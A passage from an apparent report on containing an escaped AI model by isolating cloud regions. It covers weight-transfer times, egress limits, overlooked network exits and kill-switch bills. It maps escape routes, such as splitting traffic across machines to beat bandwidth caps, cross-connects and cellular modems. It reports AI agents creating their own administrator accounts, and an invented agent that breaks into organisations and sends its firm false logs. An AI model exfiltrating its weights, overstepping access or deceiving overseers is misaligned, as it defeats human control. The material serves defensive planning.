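Customers control some of these settings. On AWS, an organization can block regions in its access policy, and blocking even one destination region stops cross-region inference from working properly. Microsoft publishes a policy rule that disables a chosen type of deployment, but responders should check whether it stops existing deployments.

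### How long it takes to move the weights

Unauthorized copies are harder to find because nobody will have recorded them. But a large model's weights are big files, and responders can calculate how long it would take to send them. The time in seconds is the file size in bits (bytes times eight) divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), and the largest models have more than a trillion. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 TB. Developers store models at different levels of precision, so the table also gives times for the same model at half a byte and at two bytes per parameter.

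| Connection speed | Half a byte each (0.525 TB) | One byte each (1.05 TB) | Two bytes each (2.1 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 42 seconds | 84 seconds | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 14 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.9 days | 9.7 days | 19.4 days |

At data-center speeds, the weights could be copied out before anyone had read the first alert. At 10 Mbit/s, copying them would take more than a week, which would give the operators time to notice. But OpenAI took twelve days to stop its July tests, and a steady 10 Mbit/s over that time comes to about 1.3 TB, so even a limit that low would not have protected a model of this size without an alarm.

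The calculations leave out other traffic on the link, slow disk reads, and receivers with less bandwidth than the sender, any of which would lengthen a transfer.

They also leave out factors that would shorten the transfer. The transfer time depends on the combined speed of all the ways out. If a limit of 10 Mbit/s applies separately to each of 1,000 machines, together they can send 10 Gbit/s, and the transfer takes 14 minutes instead of 9.7 days. Storing the weights at lower precision shrinks the files, usually with some loss of quality. Part of the model may also have left before the responders started counting.

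Finally, the calculation covers only the weights. A password or a short program can leave in a fraction of a second at any of these speeds. And if the AI system can access a copy already in another region, it doesn't have to move the weights. A slow connection can therefore rule out a large transfer over that connection, but not an escape.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

Some developers try to use the size of the weights as a defense by limiting how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold them. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had installed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" of this kind. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected.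 It also said that building the controls had forced it to work out where data was leaving its systems, which responders would need to know anyway.

The controls were still in place in 2026. Anthropic's February report listed them first among ten security measures and described its models' weights as "multi-terabyte", so they would take longer to move than the one-byte example above. The list also includes restrictions on writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The August report lists bandwidth limits again, according to rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without saying which. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives a speed, so outsiders cannot work out how long the limits would delay a transfer.

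There are two reasons to be cautious about relying on these limits here. First, Anthropic designed the program mainly against criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people with access to the systems that process the weights, and a misaligned model running on those systems would have some of the same advantages. Second, the limits need exceptions, because Anthropic's models run on three other companies' clouds and Anthropic must have some approved way to send out terabytes of weights. If the model could use that route, a limit on ordinary traffic would not slow it down.

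Once the weights have arrived, their safety depends partly on the host. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no more secure than the providers that hold them. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in its August report, which lists new computing capacity from providers with uneven security as one reason that protecting weights is getting harder. Responders should therefore ask each host what limits it enforces, and on which connections, before they rule out a theft based on the developer's own controls.

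### What the inventory should contain

An inventory for an emergency has to combine records from three kinds of organization, though one company may fill more than one role. Google, for example, is both developer and cloud provider for its Gemini models.

| What responders need to know | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the affected weights, with the product names that use it and a digital fingerprint of each file | Only the developer, except for versions that customers fine-tuned |
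| Internal checkpoints, test deployments and research agents | Only the developer |
| Which cloud providers, government clouds and outside testers received the weights | The developer, with confirmation from each recipient |
| Which regions and servers have the model loaded now, and which could load it | Only the cloud provider for services it manages; the developer for machines it runs itself |
| Backups, caches and replicas that the provider made for its own purposes | Only the cloud provider |
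| Where each request ran | The cloud provider; the customer for its own account, where the provider offers such logs |
| Replication rules, container images, and failover and autoscaling settings in a customer's account | The customer, who knows what they are for; the provider may be able to read them |
| Programs, agent notes and credentials on the customer's own machines | Only the customer |
| The volume and destination of outgoing traffic since the system could first have escaped | Whoever runs each network |

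A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Comparing fingerprints finds exact copies under any file name but misses copies that someone has fine-tuned or stored at a different precision. Searching for unexplained files of roughly the right size would catch some of these.

The developer can prepare its entries in advance and store them outside the region it might have to isolate. The provider's entries need a live query, because autoscalers and routing systems change them throughout the day. The customer's entries will probably take longest. A popular model may have many thousands of customers, so the provider would have to use its request logs to decide which ones to call first.

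## Mapping the physical ways out: private fiber, carriers and internet exchanges

After responders list the copies of a model, they still have to work out how traffic could travel between those copies, or from any of them to the internet. Each path is a chain of switches and cables, and several companies may own parts of it. The owner of each part usually holds the building keys and router passwords needed to shut it off.

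### From a GPU server to a user abroad

Suppose a model in Amazon's Northern Virginia region sends an answer to a user in Spain. The packet leaves the GPU server over the front-end network and passes through several layers of data center switches, which Amazon runs. It then crosses the city on metro fiber to one of the zone's two transit centers. AWS calls this fiber "dedicated", meaning no one else's traffic uses it, but another company may still own it. *The State of the Network* (2026), an annual survey by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, reports that the American carrier Lumen has promoted large deals to supply metro and long-distance fiber to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

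At the transit center, Amazon can hand the packet to a tier-1 carrier, and carriers then take it across the Atlantic to the user. Or Amazon can keep the packet on its own backbone and hand it over close to the user. In 2022, Amazon had more than 410 points of presence, small sites where its network meets others, in over 90 cities.

On the second route, the packet crosses the ocean in a submarine cable that Amazon owns, shares or rents. One candidate is MAREA, which runs from Virginia to Spain. TeleGeography lists Amazon as a major buyer of capacity on MAREA, not as an owner. At a point of presence in Spain, Amazon passes the packet to the user's internet provider, which owns the last stretch. The two companies may connect their routers directly by cable or through a shared switch at an internet exchange.

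Unplugging every carrier at the Virginia transit centers would close only the first route, because packets on the second route don't reach a public carrier until Spain.

Traffic between two of Amazon's regions, such as Virginia and Ireland, also starts on the switches and metro fiber, but then stays on the backbone without passing through a carrier's routers or an internet exchange. A carrier or cable company may still own the fiber, and how it can cut off the traffic depends on what it sold. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) notes that the big technology companies hold fiber pairs on other companies' cables and also lease "managed capacity". A company with its own fiber pair normally attaches its own equipment at both ends, so the cable's owner has to disconnect the fiber by hand. With managed capacity, the cable's operator runs the equipment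 and can switch the circuit off remotely.

### The large private networks

Google's private network between data centers is called B4. *B4*, by Jain, Kumar and colleagues, describes it as connecting the company's data centers "across the planet", with very high bandwidth to a modest number of sites. It had 33 sites in 2018, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. By then B4 was larger than Google's connections to the public internet and growing faster, according to *B4 and After*, by Hong, Mandal and colleagues. If that still holds, closing all of a Google region's public connections would leave its largest links open. But Google controls both B4 and the servers that feed it, so it can measure and limit what they send before the traffic reaches a long-distance cable.

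Meta has no cloud business, but its engineers have described its private network in unusual detail. *10x Backbone* (2025) covers two separate networks. The Classic Backbone connects the data centers to the points of presence where Meta's network meets outside carriers. The Express Backbone, which started carrying traffic around 2015, connects the data centers to each other. Cutting a Meta data center off from the Classic Backbone would remove its normal route to the internet, but it could still reach every other Meta data center over the Express Backbone, and each of those has its own route out.

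Cutting only part of the Express Backbone may also fail to isolate a region. The network has eight "planes", parallel networks that each connect all of Meta's regions (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026, *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability*). Each plane has its own controller, so a fault in one doesn't spread. If responders closed seven planes, the region could still reach all the others at roughly an eighth of the usual capacity. Meta's routers can also switch to a backup path locally when a link fails, without waiting for the central controller, so they may route traffic around a partial cut very quickly. However, Meta's engineers have moved a site's traffic off one plane after another during a planned migration. An emergency team could adapt that procedure, though it would have to complete it for all eight planes.

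Meta is building another set of links, the AI Backbone, because its largest GPU clusters no longer fit on one campus. One fiber pair can carry 51.2 Tbit/s. At that speed, a 1.05 TB set of weights would cross in about a sixth of a second if the servers could supply the data fast enough. Meta needs many such pairs because the connection between two AI sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone it built over ten years.

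The optical equipment on these longer links has a spare path and moves the signal there if the first one breaks. A technician trying to cut a link might therefore unplug one fiber, see no change at the router, and have to find the second fiber as well. Meta says its staff need separate monitoring tools to see whether a circuit currently has this protection.

Microsoft has at least two relevant networks. The Illinois slides describe SWAN, which connects its data centers and uses one central system to plan traffic worldwide and make fuller use of the links. The newer AI WAN is separate, so a map of the ordinary backbone may not show it.

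The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are both building private networks between critical data centers, according to *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026). If a link in one of these networks ends in a cloud provider's building, the provider may know only that a customer's cable leaves the premises. The developer would have to describe the rest of the route.

### Who uses and owns the international cables

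TeleGeography uses the term "content providers" for cloud companies, social networks, video services, AI developers and the firms that store popular files close to users. These providers used 75% of the world's international bandwidth in 2025, according to Mauldin, who expects their use to grow ninefold by 2035. They accounted for at least 80% of demand on the trans-Atlantic, trans-Pacific and intra-Asian routes at the end of 2024. Traditional internet carriers still led on a few smaller routes, including Europe to East Asia and Europe to sub-Saharan Africa.

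These figures exclude links within a country, such as the one between Amazon's regions in Virginia and Ohio. They also cover all kinds of traffic, and Mauldin says AI traffic can't be separated out.

The same companies own a much smaller share of the cables than they use. Mauldin's list of publicly announced cables in which Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft has invested grew from 20 cables in 2017 to over 60 in August 2026, roughly a tenth of the more than 670 cable systems that TeleGeography profiles. The list also includes cables on which a company is a large customer but not an owner. A copy from 2025 named seven cables for Amazon, which was a part owner of four and a major capacity buyer on the other three. At least one other company had rights in each of the seven, and perhaps access to the equipment at its ends.

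### What carriers and exchanges can still close

A single carrier or exchange can no longer isolate a large cloud region. A carrier can switch off its connection to the region or discard packets to and from its addresses, and an exchange can disable the provider's port, but traffic would then use the remaining carriers. If every carrier at the transit centers acted together, traffic could still travel over the backbone to another region and leave there. To stop it, carriers would have to block the region's addresses at hundreds of places around the world, and Amazon's network peers with thousands of carriers.

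Losing one exchange matters even less to a region of this size. Acharya, a research fellow with the Internet Society's Pulse project, mapped the networks connected to an exchange and simulated its failure. He says such outages could cause anything from slower web pages to complete disconnection. A small provider with no other route could be cut off completely, but a region with two transit centers and several tier-1 carriers should be affected very little.

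Companies that lease fiber to a cloud provider can disconnect its links even though they don't route its traffic. But the provider rents from several of them, and one fiber pair may serve many regions. A fiber company probably couldn't tell from its own records which pairs to disconnect to isolate a particular region. Submarine cables suffer more than 100 faults a year, and the companies that use them spread their traffic over several cables, according to TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*. A provider that is prepared for such faults can also withstand one fiber company disconnecting its links.

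If fiber owners help, they should disconnect equipment at the ends rather than cut the fiber. When three cable systems off the coast of Yemen broke in February 2024, attacks on shipping delayed repairs by five months. That was an extreme case, but any physical repair takes much longer than plugging a connector back in.

Carriers could be most useful if the AI system has taken over the provider's own tools. A carrier's router has separate passwords and staff, so an intruder in the provider's control plane couldn't simply turn the connection back on. This protection depends on the carrier's own security. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, cites an investigation that compared the industry's practices to "a house full of open windows" after the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign.

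### Why it was easier to cut off Egypt

Carriers can disconnect most of a country when all its international traffic has to pass through them. In late January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. A few national carriers controlled nearly all the links abroad, and when they withdrew their BGP announcements, most of Egypt's networks disappeared from the internet within minutes. One provider, Noor, stayed online for a few more days, and some Egyptians got online by dialing foreign telephone numbers with old modems.

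Afghanistan had a similar shutdown in September 2025, when the Taliban government took the country offline for two days without anyone cutting a cable, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025). People recovering from a major earthquake lost emergency communications, airlines grounded flights and banking stopped. Satellite terminals are a common way around such shutdowns, because their traffic can come down at a ground station in another country, where the shutdown order doesn't apply.

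Carriers may not control every network exit from a cloud region. If Amazon had run a large region in Egypt in 2011 with private fiber across the border, the carriers' withdrawal would have cut off the region's Egyptian users but not necessarily its link to Ireland. To be sure of cutting that link, the government would also have had to close the cable stations where the fiber left the country. A provider that isolates its own region controls most of the exits itself.

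### Paths that a backbone map leaves out

Many large customers connect their offices to the cloud region through a dedicated circuit, which Amazon sells as Direct Connect and Microsoft as ExpressRoute. The circuit bypasses the public internet, but the office usually has an ordinary internet connection too. A program in the region that could log in to an office computer might reach the internet through it. The same could happen when a customer links its systems at two rival cloud companies.

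Edge sites, small groups of servers close to users, are another gap. Amazon's Local Zones, for example, have their own internet connections. Amazon also puts servers inside mobile carriers' facilities under the name Wavelength, and Microsoft manages similar equipment through Azure Private MEC, as *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) describes. Traffic from a server in a carrier's building may reach phones without passing near the region's transit centers. If the private link between that server and the region stays up, the region has a way out too.

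Low-capacity wireless links are easy to overlook. Technicians fit cellular modems to equipment to manage it during outages, and suppliers may put them in generators, cooling units or alarms. A site might also keep a satellite terminal for emergencies. According to US figures cited by TeleGeography, satellites account for only 0.37% of the country's international capacity. They are therefore poorly suited to moving a terabyte of weights, though they can still be used to send a password or receive instructions.

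Finally, the provider may share a building with others. Landlords of such buildings sell cross-connects, cables that run directly from one tenant's equipment to another's. The other tenant may be a carrier, a bank or a competing cloud, and the cable may never leave the building. The landlord can also be a network operator. TeleGeography's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* mentions that some data center companies run private backbones. The landlord bills for each cross-connect, so its invoices are a good place to look for these cables.

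### A path inventory for an imaginary region

In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, RAND's Vermeer says that cutting off a single building or data center "could be trivially easy". He may be right about a building with one owner and a few known cables, but isolating a full region is a larger job. The table lists the physical paths out of an invented region with three availability zones and two transit centers. Two of the zones are in the provider's own buildings, and the third is in a building with other tenants. One zone holds a GPU cluster with direct fiber to a sister site. The numbers are made up, but each kind of path exists somewhere.

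| Path out of the region | Number | Who can close it | Where to find a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to four carriers at each transit center | 8 | The provider or the carrier | Router settings and carrier contracts |
| Ports at internet exchanges | 2 | The provider or the exchange | The exchange's list of members |
| Backbone routes to other regions, two of them on leased fiber | 4 | The provider; the fiber's owner for the leased routes | The backbone map and fiber leases |
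| Fiber routes from the GPU cluster to its sister site | 2 | Whoever runs the link, which may be the AI developer | Construction records for the cluster |
| Edge site with its own internet connection | 1 | The provider | The provider's list of sites |
| Servers in mobile carriers' buildings | 2 | The provider for the link to the region; the mobile carrier for the rest | The agreement with the mobile carrier |
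| The provider's racks on customers' premises | 25 | The provider or the customer | Equipment and service records |
| Customers' dedicated circuits | 60 | The provider, the customer or the carrier that supplies the line | Customer billing records |
| Cross-connects to neighbors in the shared building | 9 | The landlord or the tenant at either end | The landlord's invoices |
| Cellular modems and satellite terminals | 7 | Anyone who can reach the device | Phone and satellite bills, and a search of the building |
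| Links for managing equipment remotely | 2 | The provider | The management network's own map |

An engineer who started with the carriers, exchanges and backbone would list 14 of the 122 paths out of the region. Those 14 would carry most of the region's traffic, and closing both them and the cluster's two private routes would do a lot to prevent a quick theft of the weights. The other 106 paths are mostly slower, but any of them could still carry a stolen credential out.

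The table leaves out the fiber between the three zones because it stays inside the boundary. To isolate only the zone with the cluster, the operators would have to add that fiber to the table and remove any path that serves only the other two zones.

For each path, the inventory should also record the room and port number at the provider's end, who can close the path and how to reach them at night, how long closing it takes, and any backup path that would take over automatically. Staff should keep a paper copy in each building, since the computer that holds the list may be unreachable after the cut. Customers order and cancel circuits all year, so someone has to check the list against the latest bills before relying on it.

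## Who can order the disconnection and who can carry it out

In an emergency, somebody with the authority to do so has to decide that isolation is justified, somebody with the right passwords or keys has to make the cut, and other companies may have to cooperate. A cloud provider that isolates its own region can do nearly all of this itself. If a government orders the cut, the officials who decide normally have no access to the equipment, so the result depends on how quickly the people with access obey.

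If an agent's controlling program and its model run in different regions, the developer can stop answering the agent's requests, the cloud provider can block the program's outgoing traffic, and the customer can shut the program down. A regulator with the legal authority could order any of them to act, but one of them would still have to carry out the order.

### Voluntary action and government orders

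Voluntary action is usually faster because the company that makes the decision also has the access needed to carry it out. The company needs no legal finding, and it can start with a small measure and widen it. The developer can reach every copy of its model that it runs itself, and the cloud provider can reach everything on its own network. Neither can reach a copy on a competitor's servers or a program on a customer's own computer.

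In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND's Vermeer says companies have little incentive to cut off their own systems voluntarily, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Contracts may also discourage them. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, most AI contracts let the supplier suspend a service that has become unlawful, usually without liability. A government order would therefore protect a company from its customers' claims, whereas acting on its own suspicion might not.

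A government order can also compel an unwilling company to act, and it can apply to several competing providers at once. It can take effect abroad, because a company can remotely shut down a service in a foreign data center. According to the commentary on Mondaq, hosting a model in the UK doesn't protect British businesses from an American order to its developer. A government has much less power over a foreign company. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of some high-risk systems, but it is unclear how they would enforce this against a system hosted outside the EU.

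### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could stop an AI system both quickly and legally by cutting its electricity. It lists the power cut as the last of six escalating responses.

| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
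| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control |
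| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, owners of shared data centers | There are many parties to reach, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

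The rungs are in order of escalation, with power last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. But the reasons for failure show why compelled disconnection (rung 5) is less practical than voluntary disconnection (rung 2). Officials who compel disconnection have to work from the outside through companies that each control only part of the network, while voluntary disconnection takes one or two companies changing equipment they already control.

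In the imaginary region with 122 paths, a willing provider could close almost all of them from its own end. If the provider were unwilling, officials could ask carriers to close eight connections and exchanges to close two, but neither could close the two backbone routes on the provider's own fiber. To close those, officials would have to compel the provider or send people into its buildings. Compulsion is therefore most effective when applied to the provider.

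Colgan and colleagues identify four situations in which the earlier steps fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system is using the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They point out that a capable system could cause all four at once by deceiving or threatening staff and falsifying what they see. An emergency plan shouldn't treat these failures as independent accidents.

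In an example invented by Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data center that rents space to many companies. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs. The firm could disconnect the agent but sees no reason to. The developer has no control over the agent or the hardware. The owner of the building could pull the cables, but would have to rely on somebody else's claim that a paying tenant's machines were dangerous. If the companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get the agent shut down is through the courts, which takes time.

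Critics say current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The one recent case in which a government took AI models offline suggests that the way such decisions are made also needs more work.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled access for everyone.

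The facts and the law were both in dispute, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The government said a trusted partner had bypassed the model's safeguards and shown that it could help make a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. It was also unsettled whether using a model remotely counts as an "export." Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have such a power but had warned against its abuse. Rozenshtein considered the order, which came amid open political hostility toward Anthropic, the kind of abuse Amodei had described.

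The order concerned what people might do with the models, and nobody claimed that the models had escaped, so it is weak evidence about stopping a system that resists. It is much better evidence that an order can affect users it doesn't name, because Anthropic couldn't cut off the one group named in the order without cutting off every user.

Officials might order a provider to disconnect one agent, and the provider might be unable to tell that agent's traffic from the customer's other traffic. It would then have to block all of the customer's traffic. If it didn't trust its software controls, it might have to disconnect the cluster or the region. Before issuing an order, officials should ask the provider for the smallest unit it can reliably cut off and who else depends on that unit. Providers could work this out in advance, since it depends mostly on how they have built their systems.

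### Three proposals for emergency powers

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a government minister shut down AI systems or the data centers that host them (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*).

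| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | Secretary of State |
| Models | Large commercial ones | Advanced ones sold in the US | Yes |
| Data centers | Not as such | None reported | Yes |
| Carriers and other networks | No | None reported | None reported |
| Required equipment | The means to stop the model, end access to it, suspend accounts and shut it down | A kill switch | Equipment in data centers for carrying out a shutdown |
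| Drills | None | None reported | Regular exercises |
| Appeal | To the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | Companies decide, so there is no government order to appeal | To the High Court |

The American bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud provider that sells access to another developer's model might meet this test, but the provider's duties would concern the model and not the network. The firm in the Brown example would probably be too small. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might be large enough, but an order would then go to a company with no control over the agent.

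The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The government could therefore act before anyone was hurt if it knew about the incident, but companies would have 15 days to report one. OpenAI recognized the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so under that deadline it could have waited until August 4 to report it.

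The bill might not have covered that attack anyway, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Breaking into another company's servers arguably fell outside the test, but a responder shouldn't have to settle that question during an emergency. The competing FRONTIER Act may leave a smaller gap. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

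A company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check this by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

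The bill has a fairly complete procedure for deciding and appealing, so Brown's criticism applies to it well. The bill requires a company to be able to shut down its model but not to practice doing so. A company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not have violated the law, which is reasonable for paperwork but less so for a switch that fails during an emergency. Shutting down the model also wouldn't stop programs it had already started elsewhere. The Secretary might be able to order a network cut as well, because the actions listed in the bill are only examples, but the bill doesn't require anyone to prepare for one.

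The criticism applies less to the British amendment, which requires both equipment and exercises. Data centers would also have to take corrective measures and monitor for further incidents before resuming. However, the government would have to give them as much notice as possible so they could challenge the decision in the High Court. The notice would protect them against a mistaken order, but it may also warn an AI system that can read the operator's messages.

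None of the proposals had become law as of the latest reports. On November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls. Democrats also won the Senate, but Donald Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

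On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Republican Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the request, but the Senate can still hold an ordinary vote later. Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House on September 24. The British amendment had the support of 11 MPs in May but not of the government, and in July it was still only a proposal.

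### Abuse, attackers and economic harm

Lieu uses the June order to argue for his bill. The government already had a way to take models offline, he writes, but it was a "blunt trade instrument" without defined thresholds or any step between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. A law with published triggers and a right of appeal would make abuse harder than it was in June, but it wouldn't remove the risk. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many ordinary software failures, and an administration could use that breadth against a company it disliked. The requirement that an order be proportionate helps only if a court can review the order before the company has lost its customers.

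A shutdown mechanism could also become a target for attackers. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that data center chips could stop working unless a message from the authorities arrived every minute. If that message came over the network, isolating the data center would shut down its chips too. But anyone who blocked the message could stop every chip that relied on it, including those running hospital systems.

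Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Act would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers, so an attacker couldn't use the department's computers to switch off a model. An attacker could still forge an order or a message withdrawing one. Companies and officials should therefore agree beforehand on a way to confirm orders without relying on any system the AI could have reached.

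Paul's objection in the Senate was mainly economic. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight if officials ordered one too readily or without clear standards. Cutting off a whole region would also affect customers who don't use AI.

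To limit such harm, the AI Kill Switch Act directs Homeland Security to consider milder measures when it writes the rules, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. Customers could also limit the harm by stopping their own agents, but few seem ready to do so. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. In an emergency, most of them would have to wait for the developer or the cloud provider, whose actions may affect many more people.

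## Keeping operator access through out-of-band networks

Engineers normally manage a region's equipment through the same network that carries its customers' traffic. If they cut that network off from the outside, they may lose their own access too. They would then be unable to shut down the AI system's servers, reconnect the network or check whether the system was still running. An engineer writing for the Internet Society warns that staff who lose management access often can't turn a device off.

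Large operators guard against this with an out-of-band network, but a failure in any of its several parts can lock staff out.

### How an engineer gets in

Suppose a region's internet and backbone links are down, and an engineer at home needs to change a setting on one of its routers. The engineer first needs a circuit into the building that doesn't depend on the provider's own network, such as a line from another carrier, a cellular modem or a satellite terminal.

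The circuit leads to a console server, a small computer with cables to many routers and switches. Each cable plugs into a device's console port, which accepts typed commands even if the device has no working network address. Console servers often use a 4G cellular connection, according to Professional Security's *About outages*.

Many devices also have a management port, a network socket reserved for administrators. It is faster than a console port, so engineers prefer it for copying logs or installing software. But it needs a working address and a second set of switches and cables to connect it.

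Servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main circuit board with its own software. According to CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, a BMC runs separately from the server's operating system and allows remote control even when the server is shut down. An engineer can use the BMC to switch the server on or off, watch its screen or reinstall its software. According to Supermicro's *Security Best Practices for managing servers with BMC features enabled in Datacenters* (2022), most of that manufacturer's models connect the BMC either through its own port or through one shared with ordinary traffic. If the port is shared, unplugging the server from the production network also cuts off its BMC.

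The same problem can affect the whole management network. The US National Security Agency's design guide *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares two ways of building one. A physically separate network has its own cables and switches. A virtual network is cheaper but less secure, and uses software to keep management traffic apart on the cables that also carry production traffic. If operators unplug those cables, they lose management access too.

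With a working path, the engineer still has to log in. Routers and BMCs usually check passwords with a central login system, which may be unreachable during the isolation. Operators therefore create emergency ("break-glass") accounts whose passwords each device can check by itself. Each device should have a different password, so that one leaked password doesn't give access to all of them, and staff should keep the passwords on paper in a safe at the site. If an account also requires a code from a phone or a security key, that second step has to work without a network connection.

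Emergency accounts matter even more if an AI system has compromised the central login system. After OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts in July 2026, a valid login no longer proved that the user was a person. An emergency account avoids that problem only if no agent has been able to read its password.

### Facebook, October 4, 2021

Facebook (now Meta) accidentally cut all of its data centers off from the internet and from each other. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer issued a command during routine backbone maintenance to assess available capacity, but it took down every backbone connection. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug stopped it from working.

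The next failure was automatic. Facebook's smaller sites answered DNS queries. If their DNS servers could not reach the main data centers, they were set to treat this as a fault in the site's own connection and withdraw the BGP announcements for their own addresses. With the backbone gone, every site did this at once. The DNS servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the effect to someone having "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once.

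Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network, which was down. The loss of DNS also broke many of their internal tools for investigating the outage, and the out-of-band network failed as well. Facebook didn't explain why in its account. One engineer asked on the mailing list of NANOG, a forum for North American network operators, whether the loss of DNS had also broken the out-of-band network. If so, separate cables didn't help because staff or their software still had to look up a name to use them. A printed list of numeric addresses would be a cheap precaution.

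Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, which it had made hard to enter. The routers and other hardware it had chosen were hard to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the procedures that let them enter and work on the machines before they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone. The whole outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

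Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth the delay. A company planning to isolate an AI system has even more reason to keep its buildings hard to enter, since an intruder or a deceived employee could plug a cable back in. But the company can avoid much of the delay by authorizing a few people in advance and keeping some of them near each site.

### Rogers, July 8, 2022

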